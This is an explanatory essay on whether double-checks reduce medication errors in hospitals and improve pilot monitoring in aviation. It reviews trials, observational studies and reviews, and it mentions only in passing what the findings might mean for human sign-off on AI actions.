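# Do independent double-checks reduce errors in medicine and aviation, and what does the evidence predict for human sign-off on AI actions?

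## What a double-check is and why two checkers should catch more than one

In a double-check, one person verifies a task that another has done or is about to do. Many hospitals require one before a nurse gives certain drugs. Airlines use a version of it in the cockpit, where one pilot flies and the other monitors. Sign-off on AI actions applies the same idea, since a person must approve an action the system proposes before it goes ahead. How many more errors the second person catches depends heavily on how the check is done.

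Suppose a doctor orders 3 units of insulin, and a nurse misreads the order and draws up 5. The nurse holds out the vial and syringe to a colleague and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague sees insulin on the vial and 5 units in the syringe, and agrees. The colleague misses the mistake because they compared the syringe with what the nurse said and never looked at the order. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, gives the nurse's question as an example of how not to ask for a check.

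If the nurse instead names no drug or number and asks only whether the medication and dose are right for this patient, the colleague has to open the order. The colleague finds 3 units there and reads 5 on the syringe, so the two nurses have to resolve the discrepancy before anyone gives an injection. WA Health's *Independent double checks* poster for hospital staff in Western Australia words the question in roughly this way.

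In a primed double-check, the first person tells the second something about what to expect, such as the drug or the dose. In an independent double-check, each person checks separately, without knowing what the other found or expects, and they compare results afterwards. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) describes pharmacy departments that keep the two checks apart by having staff leave finished items in a separate area for someone else to check later.

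Hospital records seldom show whether a double-check was independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* that routine practice ranges from separate verification to joint confirmation, so a documented check is not necessarily an independent one. A second signature is evidence that a check happened, but not that the nurses worked separately or caught anything. Staff also disagree about what a double-check requires. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential, while three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

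### Comparing, calculating and judging

In *What are we doing when we double check?* (2020), Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach define a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. A double-check is the same comparison made twice. It doesn't require two people, so one nurse who compares the label and prescription twice has double-checked. A barcode scanner can also perform a check. Hospitals mostly use "double-check" to mean a check by two people, which is the sense relevant to sign-off.

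Pfeiffer and colleagues separate checking from two other activities that are often called by the same name. Working out a dose is a calculation, because it generates new information. Asking whether the order makes sense for the patient is what they call a plausibility review. The nurse uses professional knowledge to judge the order and may notice, for example, that the drug needs a different carrier solution. In the insulin case, a colleague who carefully compares the syringe with the order will catch a misread order, but will pass a dangerous order that the nurse has followed exactly unless the colleague also considers whether the order suits the patient.

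ISMP wants both practitioners to ask, during the double-check, whether the drug suits the diagnosis and whether the dose suits the patient's weight and laboratory results. Pfeiffer and colleagues doubt that people can switch so easily from matching items to reflecting on them, and they would give plausibility reviews their own time and place. They cite a study by White and colleagues that added a question meant to prompt critical thinking to a bedside checklist and found no improvement in the detection of clinical decision errors. One study does not settle the matter, but the distinction between matching and reviewing helps in interpreting the evidence, because catching a wrong label and catching a bad order are different tasks.

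Calculations are easier to check independently than comparisons. A second person can work out a dose from scratch and write down the answer before looking at the first person's figure. To compare two items, however, the checker has to read one first, and that creates an expectation about the other. *Double-Checking* (David U, 2003) reprints a case in which a pharmacist correctly worked out that an infant needed 0.068 mL of interferon but typed 0.68 into the computer. A second pharmacist redid the calculation, also arrived at 0.068, and then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068. The second calculation was independent, but the comparison still failed because of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see.

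For this reason, Pfeiffer and colleagues argue that procedures can limit confirmation bias in a comparison but cannot remove it. They suggest, for example, reading the digits of an infusion rate from right to left. They would also replace the term "primed" with a description of what each procedure does to reduce the bias. The term is still useful, because an observer on a ward can hear whether one nurse tells another the dose but cannot observe their expectations.

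Hospitals often single out high-alert medications for double-checks. These drugs, such as insulin, the blood thinner heparin, and opioids, carry a heightened risk of serious harm when used in error. According to ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024), mistakes with them may be no more common than with other drugs, but the consequences are worse. A bedside check should stop medication administration errors, which are doses given in a way that departs from the prescriber's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. By this definition, a nurse who gives what a mistaken order calls for has often made no administration error, even if the patient comes to harm.

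### Two pilots

Airline crews divide the work differently, with one pilot flying and the other monitoring. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the current and projected path, cross-checks the other pilot's actions, speaks up when something looks wrong, and handles supporting tasks such as the radio. According to SKYbrary's *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, the captain decides before each flight who will fly all or part of it, so a captain may spend a whole flight monitoring a first officer.

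The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". In *AC 120-71A* (2003), the US Federal Aviation Administration preferred the newer name because accident data, studies of crews and pilots' own experience all pointed to the importance of monitoring. But AIN's *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles* (2015) reports the agency's finding that operators' manuals did not always clearly define the two roles and their tasks.

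One example of a cockpit cross-check is the procedure the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) recommends when air traffic control assigns a new altitude. The pilot monitoring sets the altitude in the altitude alerter, a device that warns the crew if the aircraft strays from it, and then points at the setting while telling the pilot flying the new figure. The pilot flying repeats the figure while also pointing at the alerter.

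In hospital terms, this is a primed check, because one pilot announces the number before the other confirms it. Unlike in the insulin case, a pilot flying who also heard the controller has a separate source to compare with the setting. A pilot who missed the radio call can confirm only that the alerter matches what the colleague said. Crews also have checks that use separate displays. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Standard Calls* (2000), "cross-checked" confirms that the crew has checked the information at both pilot stations.

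Monitoring also continues throughout the flight, whereas the nurse's colleague checks once, before the injection. Human sign-off on an AI system's action is usually closer to the colleague's check.

### The arithmetic

The case for a second checker rests on multiplying the two checkers' miss rates. If the first checker misses 1 error in 10, then 100 of 1,000 errors get through. If the second also misses 1 in 10, and is no worse on these 100 than on any others, only 10 remain, so the two together miss 1 error in 100.

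The condition in the middle carries the whole argument. The general rule for checkers A and B is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A has missed)

The vertical bar means "given that". What counts is how often B misses the particular errors that A has already missed, and this can differ a great deal from how often B misses errors in general. With A's miss rate fixed at 10%, the outcome for 1,000 errors looks like this:

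| Relation between the checkers | Errors A misses | Share of those that B also misses | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| An intermediate case | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Complete dependence | 100 | 100% | 100 |

Under complete dependence, the second checker adds nothing. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, considered both extremes for a person who checks another's work. They called full independence "most unusual" and thought complete dependence was also unlikely. They expected most real pairs to fall in between, and they divided that range into levels of dependence for use where nobody had measured the conditional rate.

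Probability theory limits how dependent two checkers' misses can be. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, show that when the second event is rarer than the first, it cannot accompany the first every time. If checker A misses 200 of 1,000 errors and checker B would miss only 100 of the same 1,000, then B must catch at least half of what A missed. Dependence can also be negative, with B especially good at finding what A overlooks. For two checkers who each miss 10%, the number that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per 1,000. We can therefore predict little about how many errors a pair will catch from measuring each checker alone.

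Working separately does not guarantee independence in this statistical sense. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 errors are obvious and the other 100 come from a label so badly printed that everyone misreads it. Two checkers who work in different rooms and never speak will each catch 90% of the errors, but they will miss the same 100. U, drawing on the engineer and psychologist John Senders, distinguishes two kinds of error. A second person is unlikely to repeat a slip that arises in the first person's head, such as a miscalculation, but both people tend to make errors that come from the task itself, such as misreading a hard-to-see decimal point.

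Sharing the job has other effects that can make both checkers miss the same error. Each may try less hard knowing that the other is checking (social loafing), or both may wait for the same machine to flag a problem (automation bias).

ISMP calculates that if the person doing a task makes an error 10% of the time and the checker detects 95% of errors, only 0.5% of tasks end in an uncaught error. This is correct if the checker detects 95% of the errors that actually occur, but the evidence for that rate is limited. Both of the 95% figures that ISMP lists come from pharmacy work. Its table also includes a detection rate of 58% in anaesthesia, and one of 15% for wrong-patient errors in a simulation where the nurses' checklist had no prompt to verify the patient's identity. At those rates, 4.2% and 8.5% of tasks would end in an uncaught error.

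### What the studies measure

A detection rate is the share of errors present that the checker or checkers notice. To calculate it, researchers have to know how many errors there were, so they usually plant them. Alsulami and colleagues review a simulation at a Toronto hospital in which ten nurses checked chemotherapy pumps containing errors. The nurses found 76 of 130 errors (59%) with a new checklist and 66 (51%) with the old one.

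Alsulami and colleagues also report an Australian trial on geriatric wards, where the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the drugs (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 3.51) and 2.12 when two did (1.69 to 2.55). A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, allowing for chance.

Ward studies often express such a comparison as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an error under double-checking divided by the odds under single-checking. The odds are the number of doses with an error divided by the number without one. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds of error with double-checking. The ratio for the Australian figures is about 0.71. If the confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

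When errors are common, an odds ratio can make the difference between two systems look larger than it is. If 50 in 100 doses contain an error under one system and 60 in 100 under another, the first system's error rate is 17% lower, but the odds ratio is 0.67, which could be misread as a one-third reduction in the error rate.

Error rates also depend on what researchers count and how hard they look. The Australian trial found about 3 errors per 1,000 doses, while Alsulami and colleagues cite a British estimate of almost one dose in five. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons across studies.

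Detection rates and error rates measure different things. The Toronto simulation measured how well nurses find errors that are known to be there, during a session set aside for checking. A ward's error rate measures how many errors remain, which also depends on how often the first nurse errs, whether a colleague is free to check, whether the two work separately, and whether anyone acts on a doubt. A second nurse could catch half of all errors and leave the ward's error rate unchanged if the first nurse, relying on the check, made twice as many.

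## Four views on whether second checks are worth having

Hospitals adopted double-checks long before anyone measured their effect on error rates. According to *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), the practice dates from the 1960s, when US hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. The reasoning was that a second nurse would catch what the first missed, just as a spare part keeps a machine running when the first part fails. Hospitals elsewhere took up the practice without testing whether it worked that way on their wards.

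In England, regulation calls for a double-check only of intravenous drugs and medicines that need a complex calculation. Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* that many hospital trusts have adopted the practice more widely over the past 25 to 30 years, usually after investigating an error. They suspect that policies grew one incident at a time. After a mistake with an intravenous fluid, for example, a trust adds intravenous fluids to its list, and nobody evaluates the change because it seems obviously sensible.

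The lists now vary widely. Halligan and colleagues compared 82 trust policies and found that all of them required a double-check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, where a second person also guards against theft. About 78% required one for every medicine given to a child. For insulin, some trusts double-check every dose, some double-check only those drawn from a vial, and some let the patient act as the second checker. Although 63% of the policies called for an independent check, only 26% explained how to do one or why independence matters.

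### Use few checks and keep them separate

ISMP defends double-checks but wants hospitals to be selective. It does not recommend them for every high-alert medication, every high-risk task or every vulnerable patient, including children. Its main reason is that each unnecessary check leaves less time to do the necessary ones properly, and lack of time is a recurring theme in studies of failed double-checks. ISMP Canada similarly warns of "checking fatigue", according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024).

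In ISMP's view, a hospital should choose its double-checks by risk rather than tradition, starting with the drugs and tasks where a mistake would do the most harm, such as intravenous insulin, heparin or chemotherapy. It should then decide which error it wants to catch, what someone would have to verify to catch it, and whether a second person is the best means. A barcode scan at the bedside is more reliable for catching a wrong drug, dose or patient, but a second person may be the best safeguard available against a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a mixed-up line.

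The hospital should also look at the safeguards it already has. ISMP gives the example of a cancer patient's body surface area, which staff use to work out doses. The prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists may all have calculated or confirmed it already, so another nurse's calculation would add little. But perhaps nobody is checking that the order is for the right day of the right treatment cycle. ISMP would use the double-check for that, preferably in the pharmacy, before the drug reaches the ward.

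Even a well-placed check protects less well than a process that prevents the error. ISMP would first consider physical barriers, standardised procedures and computer alerts that block a dangerous step. It warns hospitals against using double-checks to make up for a process that needs redesign.

ISMP defended this position against a systematic review, a study that gathers and grades the research on a question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 studies and found "no solid evidence-base" for the practice. ISMP responded to the online version in 2019 with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that most of the studies were weak, but argued that this was a poor reason to abandon a safeguard.

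Ten of the 13 studies were rated poor or fair, and five relied at least partly on incident reports or staff reporting their own errors. Six measured only whether nurses carried out the checks. Three specified whether the checks were independent or primed, and only two tested double-checks reserved for a few high-alert drugs. If ISMP is right, the review provides little evidence against selective, independent checks, because researchers had hardly studied them.

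ISMP also overstated the evidence when it argued that all seven studies that looked at errors found fewer with double-checking. One was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, too few to rule out chance, and Koyama and colleagues counted it as showing no significant association. In another, according to Koyama and colleagues, 9 of 10 errors reached patients under double-checking, compared with 16 of 23 under single-checking.

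The two sides also disagree about how much harm double-checks could prevent. Koyama and colleagues note that only about 1% to 4% of medication administration errors cause harm, so even a large reduction in errors might spare few patients. ISMP sees this as a reason to reserve double-checks for drugs where one mistake can be catastrophic. Koyama and colleagues accept that preventing such disasters matters, but say that evidence about them is hard to find.

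### Stop requiring them

Johanna Westbrook, a patient-safety researcher at Macquarie University in Australia and a co-author of the review, wants to end mandatory double-checking. In May 2026 she called it a low-value practice, meaning one that takes time without improving patients' outcomes. A nurse who needs a second check has to find a colleague, who often has to interrupt other work. Meanwhile, the patient may be waiting for pain relief or an urgent antibiotic. Westbrook says each second check takes six to nine minutes, which nurses could spend talking with families or watching for signs that a patient is getting worse.

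At a children's hospital in Grand Rapids, Michigan, the software made these delays worse. When a nurse scanned a high-alert drug, the computer locked until a second nurse signed off. Patient Safety Solutions reports that finding the second nurse took 7.5 minutes on average and sometimes as long as 32. The hospital had already run at least four projects in five years to get staff to follow the double-check procedure, according to the Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021). The hospital eventually moved to single checks, though nurses can still ask a colleague when they have a question.

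Westbrook does not think that making the checks more independent would make the double-checking rule worth keeping. In her team's simulation trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), experienced nurses caught more errors when two of them checked separately, but nurses with less than five years' experience did not. Nurses also told the researchers that separate checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

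She adds that nurses in the 1960s learned largely through hospital apprenticeships, whereas today's Australian nurses have university degrees, and more than 40% hold postgraduate qualifications. Hospitals have also gained barcode scanners, electronic medication records and better packaging. Yet many hospitals have lengthened their lists of mandatory checks.

Westbrook would drop the rule and let nurses decide when a dose needs a second check. She leads the Safe-Check Program, a $5 million project to replace double-checking with "strengthened" single-checking in ten Australian hospitals. Current policies require two nurses for 70% to 90% of the medicines given to children, according to Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids*. ISMP Canada is a partner in the project, so the two camps may be closer than their public statements suggest. Both want fewer routine double-checks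 and differ mainly over whether the hospital or the nurse should choose which ones remain.

A nurse's judgement can catch errors that a routine comparison would miss. Patient Safety Solutions describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The barcode system confirmed that the drug and dose matched the order, and the nurse gave the injection. The nurse then had second thoughts, tested the patient's blood and treated the low blood sugar.

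But nurses ask for help only when they sense a need for it, and a nurse who misreads an order for 3 units as 5 has no reason to doubt the dose. Westbrook's earlier ward research does give some support for leaving the choice to nurses. The Partnership Centre for Health System Sustainability's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…* reports that when double-checking was optional, the doses nurses chose to double-check contained fewer errors. But the researchers did not assign those checks at random, so the nurses who asked for them may simply have been more careful.

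Westbrook used to be more cautious, at least about pharmacies. After that ward research, she advised pharmacists to keep following recommendations for independent double-checks until more evidence was available, according to Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors*.

Hospitals may also find the rule hard to drop. Nurses feel reassured when a colleague shares the responsibility, and Halligan and colleagues suggest that this emotional support may be valuable even if the check catches nothing. ISMP warns that staff often think the existing number of checks is exactly right. Koyama and colleagues add that a hospital could face legal consequences if a serious error occurred after it dropped the rule.

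### Treat monitoring as a skill

An airline crew already has a second pilot for the whole flight, so aviation researchers have concentrated on improving that pilot's monitoring. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (2002), by US Airways captains Robert Sumwalt and Ronald Thomas and NASA human-factors scientist Key Dismukes, describes monitoring as potentially "the last line of defense" against an accident. The three accept that people are not naturally good monitors, but believe that training and better procedures can make them considerably better at it.

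They blame poor monitoring partly on how airlines organised the work. Lists of the second pilot's duties typically covered the radio, landing gear and flaps, but left out monitoring. Crews also had little incentive to monitor. If a first officer delayed entering takeoff data in order to watch a complicated taxi route, the captain might notice only the delay. Other causes are psychological, since people prefer to finish a task before turning to the instruments, and serious errors are so rare that watching for them becomes boring.

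US Airways redesigned its procedures to address these problems. Its manual made monitoring a primary responsibility of both pilots. When possible, crews were to discuss the approach before starting their descent, so they could give more attention to the aircraft on the way down. If one pilot was programming the flight computer, the other had to keep watching the aircraft. Instructors also introduced subtle failures in the simulator, such as an autopilot that did not level off at the right altitude. Trainees often missed them at first but usually understood the lesson by the third session. When the paper appeared, the airline was still looking for a way to compare monitoring before and after the programme, so it could not yet show how much the changes helped.

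Sumwalt later joined the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and pressed for mandatory training. Sumwalt writes in Informa Markets' *The critical role of flightpath monitoring* that a 2013 federal rule requires airlines to train pilots in monitoring but does not cover business aviation.

Observations of real flights strengthened the case for redesign. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) found that crews caught far fewer deviations from procedure than the industry generally assumed. They argue that telling pilots to follow the rules more carefully is unlikely to help, because pilots work with interruptions, time pressure and procedures that are sometimes poorly suited to human attention.

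One such procedure requires pilots to set the controls from memory and then verify them with a checklist. Many people find it hard to carefully check something they have just checked, and some pilots merge the two steps, which removes the second check. Berman and Dismukes want airlines to specify which items need a real second look, explain why, and cut excessive repetition. They also recommend pointing at each item while answering the checklist, which draws both pilots' eyes to the control and slows them down enough to look properly.

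Like ISMP, they would rather people do fewer checks and do them properly. But they put more emphasis on training and on making time in the workload for someone to watch.

### Doubt that another person adds much

Some researchers question the engineering analogy. A person who knows of a second checker is prone to social loafing, whereas a car's brake circuit performs the same whether or not the car has a second one. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) argue in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that because of this knowledge, the two checks are not independent, as they must be for their miss rates to be multiplied. Keeping the checkers in separate rooms would not restore independence if each still knew about the other.

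They build on the work of the political scientist Scott Sagan, who examined proposals to post more guards at US nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that such efforts could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. One fault may disable all the safeguards together, people may leave the work to one another, or they may take more risks because they feel protected, as when a nurse prepares a dose less carefully because a colleague will check it.

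Sagan applies the argument to the space shuttle Challenger, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. Engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal in the rocket booster. The booster manufacturer's managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal. The cold impaired both seals, and the shuttle was lost. Other accounts of the decision emphasise pressure to launch or NASA's rules for accepting risk, so the case illustrates Sagan's mechanism but doesn't prove that it caused the disaster.

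Cymek and colleagues are especially doubtful about adding a second person to watch a reliable machine. Safety experts have recommended this because people who supervise a system that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it. But in the team's laboratory experiment, participants who believed they had a partner checked the machine less often than those working alone. One diligent person can usually do the whole cross-check, so each of two people may reasonably expect their own effort to make no difference, and people tend to work less on a shared task when they expect that. The researchers conclude that redundancy may suit technical components but is "questionable" for people.

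The design researcher Don Norman takes the argument further in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault, but nobody tested this by running the review with a smaller group.

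Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees with Sagan that guards are not independent parts, but sees this only as a reason to think carefully about how many to hire. No public data showed how strongly extra guards weaken one another's performance, and adding guards can also improve it. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, while a larger force may stay and fight. Bunn would use mock attacks to measure the effect of adding guards.

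Bunn's point applies to double-checks too. Even in the intermediate case in the earlier table, the second checker halves the errors that get through. To cancel that gain, both people would have to become considerably less careful because each knows the other is checking, so the size of this effect matters more than whether it exists.

### Where the views part

Westbrook thinks the evidence is good enough to conclude that double-checks, as nurses actually do them, do not make wards safer. ISMP thinks researchers have mostly studied the wrong kind of check. They disagree partly about who has to prove their case. Westbrook wants evidence of benefit before hospitals impose the burden of double-checking, whereas ISMP wants evidence that a safeguard is ineffective before hospitals remove it. Studies that compare error rates on real wards are relevant to both demands.

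People also disagree about whether separating the two checkers would make double-checks effective. ISMP expects it would, because separate checks reduce confirmation bias. If the main problem is social loafing, separation will solve only part of it. Trials that keep the checkers apart can measure how much separation helps.

Even if separation works, hospitals may not be able to achieve it. Westbrook doubts that busy wards can keep checks separate, while ISMP believes they can if they require few enough checks. The aviation researchers' experience suggests that the result will also depend on training and on whether the procedure leaves people time to look.

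The views also differ on whether a second person can correct someone's reliance on a machine. Aviation researchers want one pilot to keep watching the aircraft even when the autopilot is flying it. Cymek and colleagues doubt that people watch more when they share the task. This matters for sign-off on AI actions because an organisation that worries about one approver trusting the system too much may add a second.

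## Do wards that double-check make fewer medication errors?

Two reviews of the published evidence found too little to answer this question. Alsulami and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 and kept 16 articles from 752 abstracts. Most of these asked staff what they thought of double-checking, through interviews, focus groups or questionnaires. Only one was a randomised trial on working wards. The reviewers concluded that the evidence could neither support nor refute the practice.

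Several studies counted only the errors that staff chose to report. At a children's hospital in Glasgow, staff reported 195 medication errors over 65 months, and 130 of them had happened despite a double-check. We can't tell from these figures whether double-checking helped without knowing how many doses staff double-checked. If they double-checked nine doses in ten, for example, a double-checked dose was less than a quarter as likely to go wrong as one that wasn't. The hospital's pharmacy also introduced double-checking during this period, and reported dispensing errors fell from 9.8 a year to 6. That comparison is based on only 39 reports, so the drop could be due to chance.

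An Australian hospital compared seven months of double-checking with seven months of single-checking and recorded nine errors in all. Alsulami and colleagues attribute five to the double-checking period and four to the single-checking period, while Koyama and colleagues report the reverse. With so few errors, neither count shows that one method is safer than the other.

Koyama and colleagues extended the search to October 2018 and included 13 studies. They rated only three as good, a rating they reserved for studies that directly observed both the checks and the errors. One found fewer errors with double-checking, another was the small simulation with an inconclusive result, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

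This lack of evidence does not show that double-checking fails, though it is easily misread that way. In a 2025 outline of an English research programme, Halligan, Baxter and colleagues write that a systematic review found that double-checking did not reduce medication-related harm. If they mean the review by Koyama and colleagues, that review found no studies of whether double-checking reduces harm.

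One trial in that review assigned five hospital units either to double-check insulin injections or to follow the usual policy, which did not require a second nurse. Over 5,238 injections, the odds ratio for errors was 0.72 in favour of double-checking, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 0.81. But that analysis treated each injection as a separate test of the policy, even though one careless nurse may give dozens. Once the researchers allowed for this, the ratio was 0.85 and the interval ran from 0.59 to 1.21, which includes no effect. In addition, nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors anonymously, while the researchers searched patients' records for errors in the other group, a difference that would make double-checking look better even if it did nothing.

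### What one avoided error costs

The randomised trial that Alsulami and colleagues found is the Australian one described earlier, which Kruse and colleagues published in 1992. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the drugs and 2.12 when two did. The trial covered 129,234 doses of tablets, inhaled drugs and creams over 46 weeks. One ward used two nurses for the first 23 weeks and one nurse after that. A second ward did the reverse, and a third used two nurses throughout.

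Errors became less frequent on all three wards as the trial went on, perhaps because staff knew that they were in a study. The design partly guards against this bias, because a general improvement would make double-checking look better on the ward that adopted it halfway through, but make single-checking look better on the ward that dropped double-checking. Koyama and colleagues raise two other problems: the analysis treated doses as unrelated even when the same nurse gave them, and some kinds of error were detected only if someone filed an incident report.

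Taken at face value, the result means that a second nurse prevented 0.86 errors per 1,000 doses, or one error for about every 1,160 extra checks. Researchers in Sydney later found that each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, preventing one error would take about 124 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work for one nurse. This calculation is only an illustration because it combines two studies with different patients and drugs.

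Kruse and colleagues estimated a much lower time. They calculated that using one nurse would save 17.1 hours per 1,000 doses, or about a minute per dose, which is 20 hours per error avoided. Checking an older patient's tablets presumably takes less time than checking a child's injection. But few errors cause harm. If 1% to 4% do, and double-checks catch harmful errors as readily as others, preventing one harmful error would take 500 to 2,000 hours even on the trial's own figures. Kruse and colleagues considered the clinical advantage of double-checking uncertain.

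The trial covered only low-risk medicines, so its result may not apply to high-alert drugs such as heparin.

### Watching nurses give medicines

A study on medical and surgical wards in Finland produced the most favourable result for double-checking in the review by Koyama and colleagues. Two nurse observers recorded how 32 nurses gave 1,058 doses to 122 patients, and the researchers compared these notes with the patients' records. Nurses double-checked 81% of the doses. The adjusted odds ratio for an error with double-checking, compared with no double-checking, was 0.44 (interval 0.27 to 0.72).

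This is a large difference, but nobody assigned the checks at random. The study tested many factors for an association with errors and kept the strongest, a method that tends to exaggerate the associations it keeps. It is also unclear what the nurses did when they double-checked. Koyama and colleagues list the Finnish checks as independent, but the Sydney researchers, who included some of the same people, later wrote that the Finnish study had not defined double-checking.

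The Sydney study recorded this detail for every dose. Over 22 weeks in 2016, Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards of a 340-bed children's hospital. Almost every nurse on those wards agreed to take part, and the observers chose at random from the consenting nurses who were available.

The seven observers had backgrounds in nursing or pharmacy and trained for eight weeks. They noted the drug, dose, route and infusion rate on a handheld device, and recorded how the nurses carried out any double-check. They stepped in only if they saw a potentially dangerous error. The observers could not see the patients' medication charts, so they did not judge whether a dose was wrong. A separate reviewer compared their notes with the charts without knowing whether anyone had double-checked the dose, so the reviewer's opinion of double-checking could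 not influence the error count.

Hospital policy required an independent double-check for most medicines. It explained the procedure in detail and included a flow chart of the nurses' roles. For the 3,563 doses that needed a check, the observers saw:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete double-check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

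A record of whether two nurses had checked each dose would have shown more than 93% compliance, but the nurses had worked separately on only one dose in a hundred, even with the observer present.

Medication safety officers in English hospitals also doubt that checks follow policy. Halligan and colleagues asked 48 of them how often checks followed their trust's rules. The most common answer, at 33%, was "some of the time", while 29% said "most of the time" and only 4% said "always". One officer wrote that a nurse will typically ask a colleague to "check this morphine" instead of asking what the drug is.

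For doses that the Sydney policy required nurses to double-check, the error rate was 72 per 100 when they did and 71 per 100 when they did not. After adjustment for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.21. The researchers also found no clear difference in their ratings of how much harm each error could have caused.

The second nurse spent an average of 7.9 minutes on an intravenous drug and 5.5 minutes on any other. The team estimated that required checks took 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital and cost about A$2.7 million a year. This estimate excludes the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. Westbrook's 2026 article puts the time at about 300 hours a day for a hospital that gives more than 3,000 doses.

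### How much the Sydney result rules out

The study did not show that double-checking reduces errors, but the interval is too wide to confirm Westbrook's conclusion that double-checking, as nurses practise it, has no safety benefit. If 71 of every 100 doses contain an error when nurses do not complete a double-check, double-checking would reduce this to about 61 at one end of the interval and increase it to about 75 at the other. A reduction to 61 would mean one error avoided for every ten checks, which take about an hour of the second nurse's time.

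The interval is wide partly because nurses skipped so few of the required checks. The researchers had only 231 doses to compare with more than 3,300, and some of the 231 had been partly double-checked. The team counted a double-check as no check if the nurses left out any step, which affected 104 doses across the whole study. If a partial check catches some errors, this method understates the benefit of double-checking.

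Nurses may also have skipped checks when a dose was simple, which would make single-checking look safer than it is, or when the ward was hectic, which would make it look more dangerous. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics, including the nurse's experience and interruptions, but they couldn't adjust for anything they hadn't recorded.

Some of the errors may have happened after the second nurse's check. The study counted a wrong infusion rate as an error, and a nurse who checks a syringe cannot stop a colleague from injecting it too fast a few minutes later. One officer in the English survey worried that checks cover "the items to be prepared not the actual admin or rate of pump". If many errors happen after the check, the total number could barely fall even if the second nurse catches a fair share of wrong doses.

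The study provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because 36 were too few to analyse and the researchers combined them with the primed ones. The result therefore applies to double-checks as staff do them when hospitals require them, which is what a manager deciding whether to keep the rule needs to know. It does not test the kind of check that ISMP recommends. Westbrook's 2026 simulation trial did test separate checks, though with planted errors instead of real patients.

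The most encouraging result came from 1,577 doses for which a double-check was optional, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of them. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95). The largest difference was in wrong doses, at 17 per 100 with a double-check and 29 without. Only seven of these checks were independent, so if the difference is real, primed checks can help.

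It is harder to say why double-checks would help here and not elsewhere. The nurses who asked for one tended to have less than two years' experience, which suggests that they asked when they felt unsure. A colleague who knows what they are unsure about may check it more closely. But those nurses were also less likely to be multitasking, which fits the earlier suspicion that they were simply more careful. The comparison could instead understate the benefit of double-checks if nurses asked for help with the doses most likely to go wrong.

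The study gives only weak support to the idea that checks work better when nurses choose them than when they are required. Just one of the two odds ratios, 0.71 and 0.89, is statistically significant, but their confidence intervals overlap for most of their length, and a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

### Removing the requirement

The 24-bed intensive care unit at the children's hospital in Grand Rapids stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs other than chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) compared the periods before and after the change, using data on 37,968 doses given to 4,417 children over 40 months.

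Reported medication errors, deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly between single-checking and double-checking. A double-check took 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.94 minutes. By the end of the study, 94% of nurses preferred single-checking, up from 59%.

The team's early figures looked even better. In 2021 the Children's Hospital Association published the team's report that the error rate for the affected drugs had fallen from 1.21% to 0.78% in the first year. The accompanying summary described single-checking as "safer and more efficient", but the longer study supports only the claim that it is more efficient.

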